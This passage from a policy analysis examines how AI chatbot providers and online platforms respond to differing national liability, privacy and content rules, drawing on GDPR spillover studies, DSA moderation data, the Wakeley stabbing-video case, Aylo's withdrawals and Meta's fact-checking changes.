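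VPN use favours a single standard. Suppose a tenth of the users outside the United States reach the American variant through a VPN, and their own countries hold the provider fully responsible. The provider's legal costs then rise by 4.5, a tenth of the difference between the permissive and strict designs in those three markets. It also keeps a little more revenue from these users, and the break-even point moves from 12% to about 15%.

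The United States is the lenient country in these figures, which is more accurate for liability over false accusations than over harm to children. If product liability suits raised the expected legal cost of a permissive chatbot there from 10 to 20, it would earn 80 and a strict one would earn 87. The provider would then choose the strict design for Americans because of American law, but to outsiders its worldwide standard would look like a Brussels effect.

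Next, suppose Australia also requires an age check that costs 6 a year to run. This reduces the value of the Australian market with the strict product from 5.2 to −0.8, so the provider withdraws. The same check in the EU would reduce the value of that market from 49 to 43, and the provider would stay. A provider may therefore leave a small market because of a rule it would accept in a large one.

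The maximum fine adds to the problem because it does not shrink with the local market. If the figures are in Australian dollars, the largest fine under Australia's new Digital Duty of Care Act is A$109.2 million, more than thirteen times what the provider earns there in a year. An 11% chance of that fine each year would alone produce the expected legal cost of 12 in the table.

A provider would be more likely to keep its product in Australia if a larger country adopted the same rule. Suppose 5 of the 6 in costs paid for a checking system that the provider already needed for Britain. The provider would then weigh only the remaining 1 against the 4.2 that Australia would be worth. Raising Australian prices by about 11% would also cover the loss, if no customers left as a result.

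### Uncertainty, reputation and bargaining

The model uses average legal costs and assumes providers know them, which they do not. An expected cost of 10 might come from a 20% chance of losing 50 or a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The second could bankrupt a company that earns about 157 a year, so the company would pay much more than 10 to avoid it. This favours the strict design in the United States, where rare verdicts can be very large.

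Uncertainty can also lead a provider to withdraw. A strict design is worth its cost only if it lowers the legal risk, and it is hard to judge whether it will under a duty as vague as Australia's. The provider may therefore withdraw temporarily, launching in other countries first while it waits for a regulator's guidance or a first court ruling. The model covers a single year, so it leaves out the value of waiting.

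Offering different versions of a product in different countries can also damage a provider's reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the criticism Nestlé faced for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. They thought AI companies were especially vulnerable to such criticism because the press watches them closely and their employees protest. American parents, for example, would have reason to complain if they learned that the same chatbot protected Australian children better.

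The complaint may also be evidence in court. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that once a company has found a risk in its EU product, American courts may think it had good reason to expect the same risk in its American product. A safer foreign version would also help a family argue that a safer design was possible. If this raised the American legal cost of the permissive variant from 10 to 13, the tie would move from 12% to 15%. Siegmann and Anderljung also note that a company might instead make its products and risk teams so different that a fault found in Europe does not clearly apply elsewhere.

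Finally, the model treats the rules as fixed, but large providers negotiate over them. A provider's threat to leave is credible only if it would lose little by leaving. In the example, the provider would give up 49 by leaving the EU, almost a third of its earnings, and 5.2 by leaving Australia. Its threat to leave Australia would be much more convincing, unless a rival chatbot were ready to take its users. According to Meyers, technology companies tended until recently to back down from threats to leave Europe or withhold new services, but more of them are now carrying out such threats.

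Governments also put pressure on each other. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* attributes the EU's deferral of parts of the AI Act partly to pressure from large technology companies and Washington, where the commerce secretary had linked tariff relief to changes in digital regulation. It adds that they found allies in member states and in the Commission. In 2014, Bradford expected foreign governments to have little power over EU rules and the strongest limits to come from inside the EU. The deferral supports her point about internal limits, but Washington seems to have had more influence than she expected. A provider that expects a rule to soften has a reason to postpone its launch or make a cheap local change instead of rebuilding its product worldwide.

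## What data protection law shows about worldwide compliance

Privacy law offers the best evidence on how companies behave when one large market is much stricter than the others. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. That spring Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere, although the regulation does not cover an American using an American service. Their announcements became the standard example of the Brussels effect. Researchers have since examined hundreds of other companies, most of which did much less.

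### What the GDPR demands

A company needs a legal ground for using personal data. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) lists the possible grounds, including the person's consent, a contract that makes the use necessary, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh. The company must collect no more data than it needs and explain what it does with the data. People can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected, ask for deletion, object to a use, and complain to a national data protection authority.

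Most of this was already in a 1995 directive, and the main change was to the penalties. Until 2016 the Dutch authority could fine a company at most €4,500, and only for failing to register its activities, while the British maximum was £500,000. Under the GDPR the maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR applies to companies based in the EU wherever their users are, and to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor them there. It does not apply when a company outside the EU serves a user outside the EU, so researchers look for a de facto Brussels effect in those cases. They can measure from a fixed date, and neither American nor Canadian federal law changed much at the time. But they have no clean comparison group, since any website with European visitors may have had a reason to react.

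### Adopting the text

Rustad and Koenig argue in *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard* that the major American data companies are bringing their policies into line with the GDPR. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the regulation's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide.

The law professors Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler tested the claim by comparing 177 companies' policies before and after the GDPR. NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, a 2024 interview with them, reports that 75% used identical wording for European and American residents. Companies were more likely to extend protections that were cheap to provide, but the strongest predictor was having an office in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the regulation seriously. Another possible explanation is that some of these companies were obeying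 the law or being cautious, since the GDPR covers data used in connection with an EU office's activities, even if the person lives elsewhere.

A company can show everyone the same privacy policy and still give people different rights depending on where they live. Pinterest showed everyone a policy that listed the rights to see, correct and delete data, but introduced the list with "If you're an EEA user", meaning someone in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. WeChat put a similar limit on its section about users' rights. A researcher who compared only the wording shown in two places would mistake both for policies that give the same rights worldwide.

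Frankenreiter allowed for this in *Cost-Based California Effects*. The title uses an older name for the same idea, which comes from the belief that carmakers built every American car to California's emission limits. The study followed the privacy policies of 693 websites, 357 of them American, from November 2017 to October 2019. Between April and July 2018, the average policy grew by about 17% on the American sites, from 3,405 words to 3,973, and by about 60% on the European sites. More than a third of the American sites added no text at all, and only 18% rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did.

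Small businesses can also produce a privacy policy cheaply with an online generator. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) examines this practice on Swiss websites before and after Switzerland revised its privacy law in 2023. A generated policy may be accurate, but a business can publish one without changing how it stores or sells data.

### Extending rights that users can enforce

Frankenreiter also had people score a sample of policies from 0 to 9 by how many GDPR requirements each met. They scored the policies of 150 American sites twice, once for what they promised Americans and once for what they promised Europeans.

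By October 2018 the average American site scored 2.98 for its treatment of Europeans and 1.23 for its treatment of Americans. Fifty-two of the 150 sites met more than half the requirements for Europeans, but only ten did for Americans. Fifty-eight sites gave Europeans better terms, and many of the other 92 gave everyone the same terms but promised little. These results are compatible with the finding that 75% of companies used one text, because one text can give Europeans and Americans different rights.

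The study then examined why some sites extended better rights to everyone. If the reason were the cost of running two systems, a single standard should be more common among sites with a larger share of European visitors. It should also be more common among smaller sites, which have fewer users over whom to spread the fixed cost of a second system. Among the 70 American sites that had improved their terms for anyone, the share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to have a single standard. The model predicted one for about 24% of shopping sites with 22 million monthly visits and 40% of those with 113 million. For a dating site with 22 million monthly visits, it predicted 81%.

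Dating sites have no obvious difficulty telling Europeans from Americans, but their customers care a lot about secrecy. Frankenreiter therefore thinks consumer demand explains much of the voluntary compliance. Frankenreiter also suggests the largest companies may have hoped to persuade American politicians that no new law was needed. The estimates are rough because they cover only 70 sites. They also concern rights that people exercise by request, which are the easiest part of the GDPR to restrict to Europeans. The result is strong evidence that companies can limit such rights by country, but weak evidence about anything built into the product.

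Facebook's conduct in 2018 shows how a company can offer legal protections to users worldwide while reducing their power to enforce them. It promised new privacy protections to everyone. Before the GDPR took effect, however, it changed its contracts with users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East, replacing its European subsidiary with an American company as their provider. The GDPR protects the customers of an EU company wherever they live, and some commentators think Facebook made the change mainly to prevent European regulators from enforcing the law on those users' behalf.

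Voluntary promises have some legal force in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. Facebook had said it would use face recognition only if users turned it on. Users in the EU had to opt in, but the feature was on by default for many Americans, which was among the allegations behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019. A US company that copies a foreign rule into its policy can therefore create liability at home, which gives it a reason to copy the rule vaguely or not at all.

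A company can withdraw rights it has granted voluntarily. In April 2018 Airbnb's US policy let any user ask for their data to be erased, but by January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

### Changing behaviour

*Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of how companies behave. In April and May 2018, nine volunteers in Canada and eight in the EU wrote to airlines and social networks asking for copies of their personal data. They sent 80 requests to 35 companies, and the paper compares the answers with those in two studies from 2013. Canadians already had a right of access under their own law, which had not changed, but the Canadian privacy commissioner could not fine companies for ignoring it.

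Twenty companies received requests from both Europe and Canada. Twelve answered both in the same or nearly the same way, four gave Europeans better answers, and four gave Canadians better answers. Microsoft sent the European a log of internet addresses that it did not send the Canadian, while Google did the reverse. Such differences seem to depend on which employee handled the request. Persistence also mattered. United Airlines sent data only to the European volunteer, who had tried a web form, a telephone line and a defunct email address before posting a letter to headquarters.

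Answers had improved since 2013. Social networks gave helpful answers to one of 11 Canadian requests in the earlier study and to five of 21 in 2018. After allowing for the type of company and the volunteer's persistence, Mahieu and colleagues estimated an 82% probability that answers had improved where EU law did not apply, and a 91% probability where it did. Their best estimate is that the odds of a helpful answer outside EU law rose by 137%, which would raise a 27% chance of success to about 47%.

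An 82% probability leaves plenty of room for error, and the Canadian baseline is 11 requests, none to airlines. Social networks had also introduced tools for users to download their data, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the GDPR. The authors reply that Canadian and European answers improved by similar amounts, so anyone who attributes the Canadian improvement to a general trend must also doubt that the GDPR caused the European one. That is a fair reply, but the GDPR may have had a smaller effect in both places than they suppose.

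Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, studied a much larger sample, 110,706 websites, between May 2017 and November 2018. They recorded how often each site contacted outside companies' servers, for instance to load advertisements or count visitors. Each contact can pass on data about the visitor, especially when the outside server sets a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same browser later. The table gives the immediate change in May 2018 in the number of outside domains a site contacted.

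| Site's location and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside domains | Domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU site, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU site, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Site elsewhere, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Site elsewhere, audience elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row covers more than 68,000 sites, and its figures are unlikely to be due to chance. But these sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2% fall is about a third of one domain. The fall was also temporary, and by November the number of outside domains had risen well above its level before the GDPR. The number that set cookies had recovered by October, then fell again around the time Safari and Firefox began blocking tracking cookies. Part of the effect may also have been ordinary compliance, because the researchers inferred audiences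 from domain names, languages and traffic rankings and could have missed some sites' European visitors.

The change that did spread may have come partly from outside suppliers. Suppliers that disclosed collecting personal data lost about 6% of their requests from websites. If a site drops such a supplier, or a supplier rewrites the code that all its customers load, the change affects visitors everywhere. Such changes are harder to confine to Europe than a right to request deletion.

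Even so, many websites confined changes to Europe. Frankenreiter cites work by Adrian Dabrowski and co-authors, who found that many sites use cookies differently for visitors in the EU and elsewhere. In Europe, The New York Times stopped using readers' behaviour to target advertisements and instead chose them by the article's subject and the reader's location, but it left its practices for other readers unchanged. Of the three responses, the change in behaviour protects people most but has the least evidence of lasting spread.

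### Blocking Europeans and leaving the market

When the GDPR took effect, several American news sites, including the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, blocked visitors from the EU rather than comply. Mahieu and colleagues note that Europe was probably not an important market for most of the companies that did this. A regional American newspaper earns little from a reader in Lyon, who is unlikely to buy from its local advertisers. Complying would cost the newspaper more than those readers are worth, as the age check did for the provider that left Australia in the earlier model.

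Rebecca Janssen and co-authors found a larger exit among mobile apps. They followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Unlike geofencing, deleting an app removes it everywhere. A strict European rule may therefore affect users in other countries by leading small developers to withdraw products those users would otherwise have had.

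Compliance costs that fall more heavily on small companies should also favour large ones. *How Privacy Policies Shape the Future of the Online Economy* (Miller, 2025), written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argues that these costs do fall hardest on smaller firms. Peukert and colleagues found that Google served fewer websites after May 2018, but its rivals lost more, so its share of the market for web tools rose by about a quarter of a percentage point from just under 30%. Their index of market concentration rose by 1.7%. They also cite a study by Garrett Johnson and co-authors that found a rise of 17%, using only the most popular sites in each country and a shorter period before the GDPR. The size of the measured effect therefore depends on which sites and period a study covers.

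### Loosening the rule

The EU may now relax the standard that these companies adopted or avoided. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. Under the draft, companies could refuse or charge for access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, such as gaining an advantage in a lawsuit. They would have to report a data breach to the authorities only if it posed a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Information would not count as personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person. The draft would also reduce the number of cookie requests and make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interest when training AI.

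The changes would keep the core rights and the maximum fines, so they fall short of repeal. They matter more for companies that extended the rules voluntarily. If a company copied the European standard because one system was cheaper, it will probably copy the looser version too, and Canadians would lose protection without any change in Canadian law. A dating site that markets itself on privacy has less reason to loosen its protections when the EU does.

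### What carries over to liability law

The GDPR record supports the prediction that companies will vary their practices by country where doing so is inexpensive. The access and deletion rights resemble the complaints procedures in liability law, such as the Australian rule that a host must act within seven days. Each request takes staff time, and a company can refuse requests from countries the law doesn't cover. Providers will therefore probably limit notice and removal procedures to countries where the law rewards them. Changes built into the product, which for a chatbot are mainly changes in training, are more likely to spread to other countries.

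Company announcements are also unreliable evidence of worldwide compliance. Facebook's worldwide promise was true of its policy, doubtful for enforcement and false for face recognition in the United States. When an AI provider says it applies one safety standard everywhere, its policy, enforcement and individual features each need to be checked.

Other lessons from data protection law apply poorly to intermediary liability. The GDPR sets rules for conduct in advance and enforces them with fines, while a liability shield only determines who pays after harm occurs. A company can copy a list of GDPR rights into its American terms, but a German court's ruling that an AI answer is the provider's own speech gives it nothing similar to copy. The café owner in Ohio gets no right to sue under German law, whatever the provider decides, so liability law can spread only by changing how providers behave.

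AI providers also have less reason to please the people affected than dating sites did. Dating sites extended privacy rights to people who were choosing whether to join. A café owner whom a chatbot falsely accuses of theft may never have used it, and the provider earns nothing from the owner's trust. Parents, however, can decide whether a child uses a chatbot, so the motive of pleasing customers should work better for child safety than for defamation.

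Fines and damages are also calculated differently. The maximum GDPR fine can rise with worldwide turnover, so it does not shrink when a company has few European users. The same is true of the maximum fines under Britain's Online Safety Act and Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, but not of the fixed maximum under the Australian codes. Damages normally depend on how many people the product has harmed and how badly, so a company with few users in a country usually owes less there.

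The main counter-argument is that both kinds of law work through expected cost, so a company that multiplies the chance of paying by the amount has no reason to care whether a regulator or a court makes it pay. The access requests support this view. The right of access barely changed in 2018, but the potential fines rose enormously, and Mahieu and colleagues conclude that companies probably changed their conduct, even towards Canadians, because they expected enforcement. The contrast between clear rules and unpredictable lawsuits is also limited. Arnal counts 46 authorities that could interpret the GDPR differently, and reports that Ireland's alone accounted for 87% of the fines, according to its 2023 annual report. Liability law also produces rules of conduct as cases accumulate, and people can claim damages under the GDPR.

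Expected cost explains how much a company will spend in response to a law, but not what it will spend the money on, so two laws with the same expected cost can affect a product differently. Suppose that under either law, doing nothing would cost a provider 10 a year in one country, and that a safety measure costs 4. If a regulation specifies the measure, and adopting it cuts the expected cost to 1, the provider saves 9 and adopts it. Under liability law, the provider has to guess whether the measure will prevent the harm or persuade a judge. If it sees a 40% chance of saving 9 and a 60% chance of saving nothing, the expected saving is 3.6, which is less than the measure costs. It is then cheaper to leave the product unchanged and pay claims or take out insurance.

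This difference shrinks as court rulings become more specific. The Munich injunction was about as clear as a regulation because it named the accusations that Google must not repeat. To test whether such rulings also change a chatbot's answers in other countries, researchers could adapt the method used for the access requests and have volunteers in Munich and Chicago ask the same chatbot the same questions before and after a judgment.

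## How online platforms have complied across countries

Social networks, search engines and video sites faced conflicting national rules on content long before chatbots did, and they have tried every response described so far. One company may use several at once. In the summer of 2025, Meta enforced the same content rules on Facebook almost everywhere, paid outside fact-checkers in many countries but no longer in the United States, and blocked news for users in Canada.

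Platforms' own rules explain much of this variety. When content breaks both a country's law and the platform's rules, the platform usually deletes it for everyone. When it breaks only the law, the platform tends to hide it in that country and leave it up elsewhere. Companies seldom leave a market over individual posts, but some have left over laws that impose a cost for each visitor or link.

### One rulebook for most removals

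From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. It relied on the existing criminal code and created no new speech offences. Fines could reach €50 million. The EU's Digital Services Act largely replaced the law in 2024.

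Facebook and YouTube first checked each reported post against their own rules and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. They then checked the remaining posts against German law and, if a post broke it, blocked that post only in Germany.

In the first half of 2018, Facebook counted complaints under German law about 1,704 posts and deleted or blocked 362 of them. YouTube counted 214,827 and acted on 58,297. These totals are a poor guide to how much the law changed what Germans could see, because most of the gap comes from the complaint forms. YouTube had built the German form into its ordinary reporting menu, while Facebook had put its form on a separate page that few people found. The German authorities fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints.

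The Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a user's content to give the user its reasons and file them in a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.7 billion decisions from 365 platforms over 180 days in 2026. Each entry records whether the platform found the content illegal or in breach of its terms.

Online platforms in the EU base almost all their moderation decisions on their own terms of service rather than on illegality. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million decisions from ten days in November 2023 and found that 99.8% rested on terms and 0.2% on illegality. The Commission puts the share based on terms at 99% for the first half of 2025. For the second half, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026)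 collected 630 million decisions by the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Its counts imply that the platforms made about 625 million of these, or 99%, on their own initiative under their own terms.

These percentages understate the importance of national law, because much illegal content also breaks the platforms' terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the Commission that when content breaks both the law and their terms, they record it as a breach of their terms. Only Snapchat systematically used an optional field to mark such content as illegal too, and it did so in 28.9% of cases. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that illegal content also breaches a platform's terms if those terms prohibit it, so a company can truthfully choose either description.

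In Amazon's entries from November 2023, about 4.7% of contract breaches cited Germany's packaging law and 3.1% cited its law on electronic waste. Amazon thus made roughly 1.1 million decisions in ten days that enforced German statutes but were recorded as breaches of its own terms. That is about four times the 261,458 decisions that all platforms together filed as illegal content.

The number of decisions is also a misleading measure of speech moderation, because Google Shopping, which lists products, filed more than half of those in the 2023 sample, often over promotional text on product pictures. The social media entries are incomplete. For late 2025, YouTube reported 30 million own-initiative removals under its terms, excluding advertisements, but the database holds 170,000 such removals. X reported 388,095 actions in response to legal notices but labelled none of them that way in the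 database.

Platforms rarely vary their decisions within Europe. In the 2023 sample, 72.7% of decisions covered the whole European Economic Area (EEA) and 16.3% covered the EU. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) studied 439 million decisions by eight social media platforms between September 2023 and January 2024 and found that 99% applied uniformly across the region. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions limited to particular countries.

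The same study found that automated decisions were quicker and more uniform than human decisions, which more often applied to a single country. This is a correlation, but it has a simple explanation. A classifier can apply one worldwide rule to millions of posts, whereas someone who knows Austrian law has to read a complaint that a post is an insult under that law. Local exceptions therefore cost a platform more per post than global deletion, contrary to the usual assumption that complying with a country's law only in that country is cheapest.

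### Hiding a post in one country

Twitter, now X, introduced a tool in January 2012 for withholding a post or account in one country while leaving it visible elsewhere. It first used the tool that October, when German police asked it to act against a neo-Nazi group's account. Users in Germany saw a notice in place of the account.

X still uses this method when it disputes an order. In February 2024 the Indian government ordered it to act against accounts and posts linked to farmers' protests. X said it disagreed with the orders but would withhold the material only in India. The news site Rest of World counted 971 requests from governments and courts in the six months after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and found that X had complied fully with 808. The count combines local withholding with worldwide deletion, so it does not show how often compliance affected users outside the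 requesting country.

Australia tested whether a platform could comply with a removal notice by hiding posts only from local users. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a livestreamed service in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley. The next day the eSafety Commissioner sent X a removal notice for 65 posts containing the video. According to the Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*, Meta and Reddit entirely removed the posts identified to them. X geoblocked its posts, making them unavailable to users in Australia.

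In April 2024, X blocked users in Australia from seeing posts with a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church, but Australians with a VPN could still watch it. Australia's eSafety Commissioner asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts from all users worldwide, and the court granted a temporary injunction that month. On 13 May, Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024).

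The Online Safety Act required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the video, and treated it as removed once end-users in Australia could not reach it. According to Capital Brief's *Judge says eSafety failed to establish global removal of stabbing video*, Kennett accepted that X could reasonably have deleted the posts, but he did not regard that as the legal test. He asked what Parliament had intended, and doubted that it wanted an Australian official to decide what people in other countries could see. He also had expert evidence that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce a global removal order. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* summarises the decision as holding that geoblocking is a reasonable step.

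The decision carries limited authority because it settled only whether to prolong an interim order. As UTS's *Bishop video* explains, X's separate argument that the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had wrongly classified the video was still open, and it was never decided. The Commissioner dropped the court case in June 2024, and a tribunal case ended by agreement later that year. In the *eSafety statement*, the Commissioner preferred to wait for a review of the Act.

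In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a search engine must remove links worldwide. The French data protection authority had ordered Google to remove certain links about individuals from search results on all its sites, and had fined it €100,000 for removing them only from its European ones. The Court held that EU law requires removal across all member states, along with measures that prevent or seriously discourage people there from finding the links on other versions of the site, but does not require removal worldwide. A national authority may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

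*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, mentioned earlier, began with a user's insulting comment about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then the Greens' leader in the Austrian parliament. After a Vienna court ordered the comment's removal, Facebook blocked it in Austria only. The Court of Justice let national courts decide, within the limits of international law, whether such an order should apply worldwide. It also allowed orders to cover identical copies, as well as equivalent wording that a platform can find without assessing each post itself.

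In these cases, geoblocking is usually enough unless a court or authority orders more. Under the French standard of "seriously discourage" and the Australian standard of "reasonable steps", a platform can comply even if some users get around the block with VPNs, which keeps separate national versions cheap to run. Platforms face a real threat of a worldwide order mainly in Europe, where they may have assets that a court can reach.

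Meta, Reddit and X responded differently to the same demand about the same video, so Australian law alone cannot explain their responses. A company that already restricts graphic violence gives up little by deleting such a video everywhere. X allowed more graphic violence, and its owner had made opposition to government removal orders part of the company's public image.

### Porn sites, news links and withdrawal

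Aylo, the Canadian company that owns Pornhub, has withdrawn from more places over content rules than any other large platform. It objects to laws that require porn sites to check that visitors are adults. These laws impose safety duties and have little to do with protection from liability for user content, but Aylo's withdrawals show how a platform can respond when it cannot comply by deleting content.

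| Place | What Aylo restricted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US states | Visitors in 22 states by January 2026 | Blocks continued in many states with age-check laws |
| France | All visitors from June 2025 | Access returned when a court suspended the rules, then ended again in July 2025 |
| United Kingdom | New users from 2 February 2026 | Some adults whose age Apple had confirmed returned in May 2026 |
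| Australia | Explicit videos for signed-out visitors, and three smaller sites altogether, from March 2026 | Adults whose age Apple had confirmed returned in October 2026 |

The American figure comes from Biometric Update's *Aylo to shutter adult content sites in the UK*. Even the British withdrawal was partial, because users who had already proved their age kept their accounts. In France, the shifts followed court rulings, according to Biometric Update's *With age verification law back on in France, Aylo blocks Pornhub again*.

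Aylo first tried compliance in Louisiana, where it introduced identity checks in 2023 and reported that its traffic fell by about 80%. After a drop that large, a company that blocks everyone loses only the revenue from the remaining fifth of its visitors, and it saves the price of the checks. Rivals that ignore the law gain the visitors who leave. Aylo gave this as its reason for leaving Britain, where its traffic had collapsed after it complied, while children could still reach other sites.

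Withdrawal is also a form of lobbying. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told KTVZ that Aylo's blocks shared the aim of reversing the trend towards age-check laws. The trend has continued. The US Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025, and 404 Media reports that more than half of American states now have an age-check law. In June 2026 the EU's top court allowed France to enforce its checks on sites based in other member states (McGrady 2026, *European Court Allows France's AV Checks on Foreign Porn Sites*), which weakened the argument that Aylo's European business was regulated only by its home state.

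Aylo came back because it had a cheaper way to comply. It had long argued that phones and computers should check a user's age once, so that each website doesn't have to. When Apple began confirming ages on its devices, Aylo accepted those checks. According to Information Age's *Pornhub is back in Australia* (2026), Apple can use an identity document, a credit card or the age of the user's account. Apple was itself responding to the laws, and no evidence shows that Aylo's absence made it act sooner.

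The return also created a legal risk for Aylo. Sugg (2026), in *Ofcom launches investigation into Pornhub owner Aylo over age verification concerns*, reports that Ofcom, Britain's regulator, is examining whether the company properly tested the new system before using it. Ofcom is not assessing how Apple runs its checks, but a platform that relies on another company's safeguard is still responsible for choosing it.

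Many people use VPNs to get around a site's withdrawal. VPN use rose in Australia soon after the March block, when Pornhub was the country's fifteenth most visited website. Utah has passed a law against companies that help residents evade age checks, and a federal judge temporarily blocked part of it in September (KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*). If such laws survive, a site that leaves a state could face claims over visitors who still reach it by VPN.

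In Canada, Meta withdrew only news. The Online News Act of 2023 requires the largest platforms to pay publishers whose news they make available. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada that August, before the payment rules took effect, and the block was still in place two years later. Google threatened to do the same, then agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

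Under Canada's Online News Act, a company owed money only if it carried news, so it could avoid paying by removing news. This was easier for Meta than for Google. Meta describes news as a very small part of what people see on Facebook, and traffic data that Reuters reported in late August 2023 showed no noticeable fall in Canadian use after Meta removed it. A search engine without news would disappoint people who were looking for it. Facebook had also blocked news in Australia in 2021 over a similar law, but restored it within about a week because the government agreed to amend the law. Canada offered no concession that satisfied Meta. The dispute was about payment, so it is weak evidence about liability, but it confirms that a company's threat to leave is most credible where it would lose little by leaving.

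### FOSTA and sites outside the United States

Congress narrowed Section 230 in April 2018 with FOSTA, which created the trafficking exception described earlier. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. States could prosecute some of the same conduct, and victims gained a clearer way to sue.

Platforms reacted to FOSTA before any court had interpreted it. Craigslist closed its American personal advertisements within two days of the Senate's vote in March, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned forums for escorts and the trade in sexual services the same week. Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, is a doubtful example, though often cited, because the FBI seized it five days before the president signed FOSTA, in a prosecution under older laws.

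FOSTA's effects spread abroad through American suppliers. In April 2018 Cloudflare, a San Francisco company that speeds up websites and protects them from attack, stopped serving Switter, a social network for sex workers. A Melbourne collective had set up Switter that spring, in a state where licensed sex work was legal. Cloudflare's general counsel called FOSTA a very bad law and linked the decision to the company's attempts to understand it. Switter found another supplier and ran for almost four more years, then closed in 2022, blaming new legislation in Australia and elsewhere.

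A website can therefore lose access to an American service over an American law even if its owners and many of its users are in other countries. Cloudflare could have tried to separate the site's American visitors from its Australian ones, but that would have cost more than such a small customer paid. AI companies that rent American computing power or build on American models depend on American suppliers in a similar way.

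The legal danger turned out to be smaller than companies' reaction suggested. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. Federal courts have since read the trafficking exception narrowly, as in the Reddit case. A company could not have known this in March 2018, when it faced a small chance of criminal charges over a section of its site that earned it little, so closing the section was the safest choice. The same reasoning may apply to AI features, which a provider can switch off in a day if a new exception makes them risky.

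### Fact-checking after Meta's change of policy

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop paying independent organisations to fact-check posts in the United States, and the programme ended there in April. According to Social Media Today, people outside the country could not at first see its replacement, Community Notes. Volunteers write the notes, and Meta publishes one only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

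The same announcement loosened Meta's rules on hateful conduct for users everywhere. Fact-checking is easier to vary by country because Meta buys it from local organisations working in local languages. One set of reviewers and classifiers applies the hateful conduct rules, so keeping a stricter version for some countries would have meant running two systems.

As of September 2026, Meta's fact-checking continued outside the United States, but the company was preparing to replace it with Community Notes, which it began testing in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Loupia (2026), in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, reports that the public cannot yet see the notes and that professional fact-checking continues during the test. Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks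 Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions, has asked the company to keep both. The Board had already warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that notes could cause harm under repressive governments, in some elections and in conflicts, and had listed factors for deciding which countries to leave out. Meta replied that it would consider them.

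The American results of Meta's Community Notes give little reason for confidence. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) uses Meta's own totals of 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes after a year and a half to calculate a rate of 0.036 notes per contributor. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July, but Meta has not shown whether the notes arrived in time to matter.

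Law probably explains some of the difference between countries. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, so a platform that dropped fact-checking in Europe would have to defend that choice to the Commission. No American law requires such an assessment, and the new administration in Washington was hostile to fact-checking. Yet Meta kept paying fact-checkers for a year and a half in Latin American countries that have no equivalent of the European duty, so caution about an untested system must also have influenced its decision.

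Meta's choice of test countries is ambiguous in the same way. It leaves out Brazil, the region's largest market, perhaps because Brazil's Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for users' posts in June 2025, or because Brazilians speak Portuguese and a test in one language is easier to run.

### Whether EU law changes speech in America

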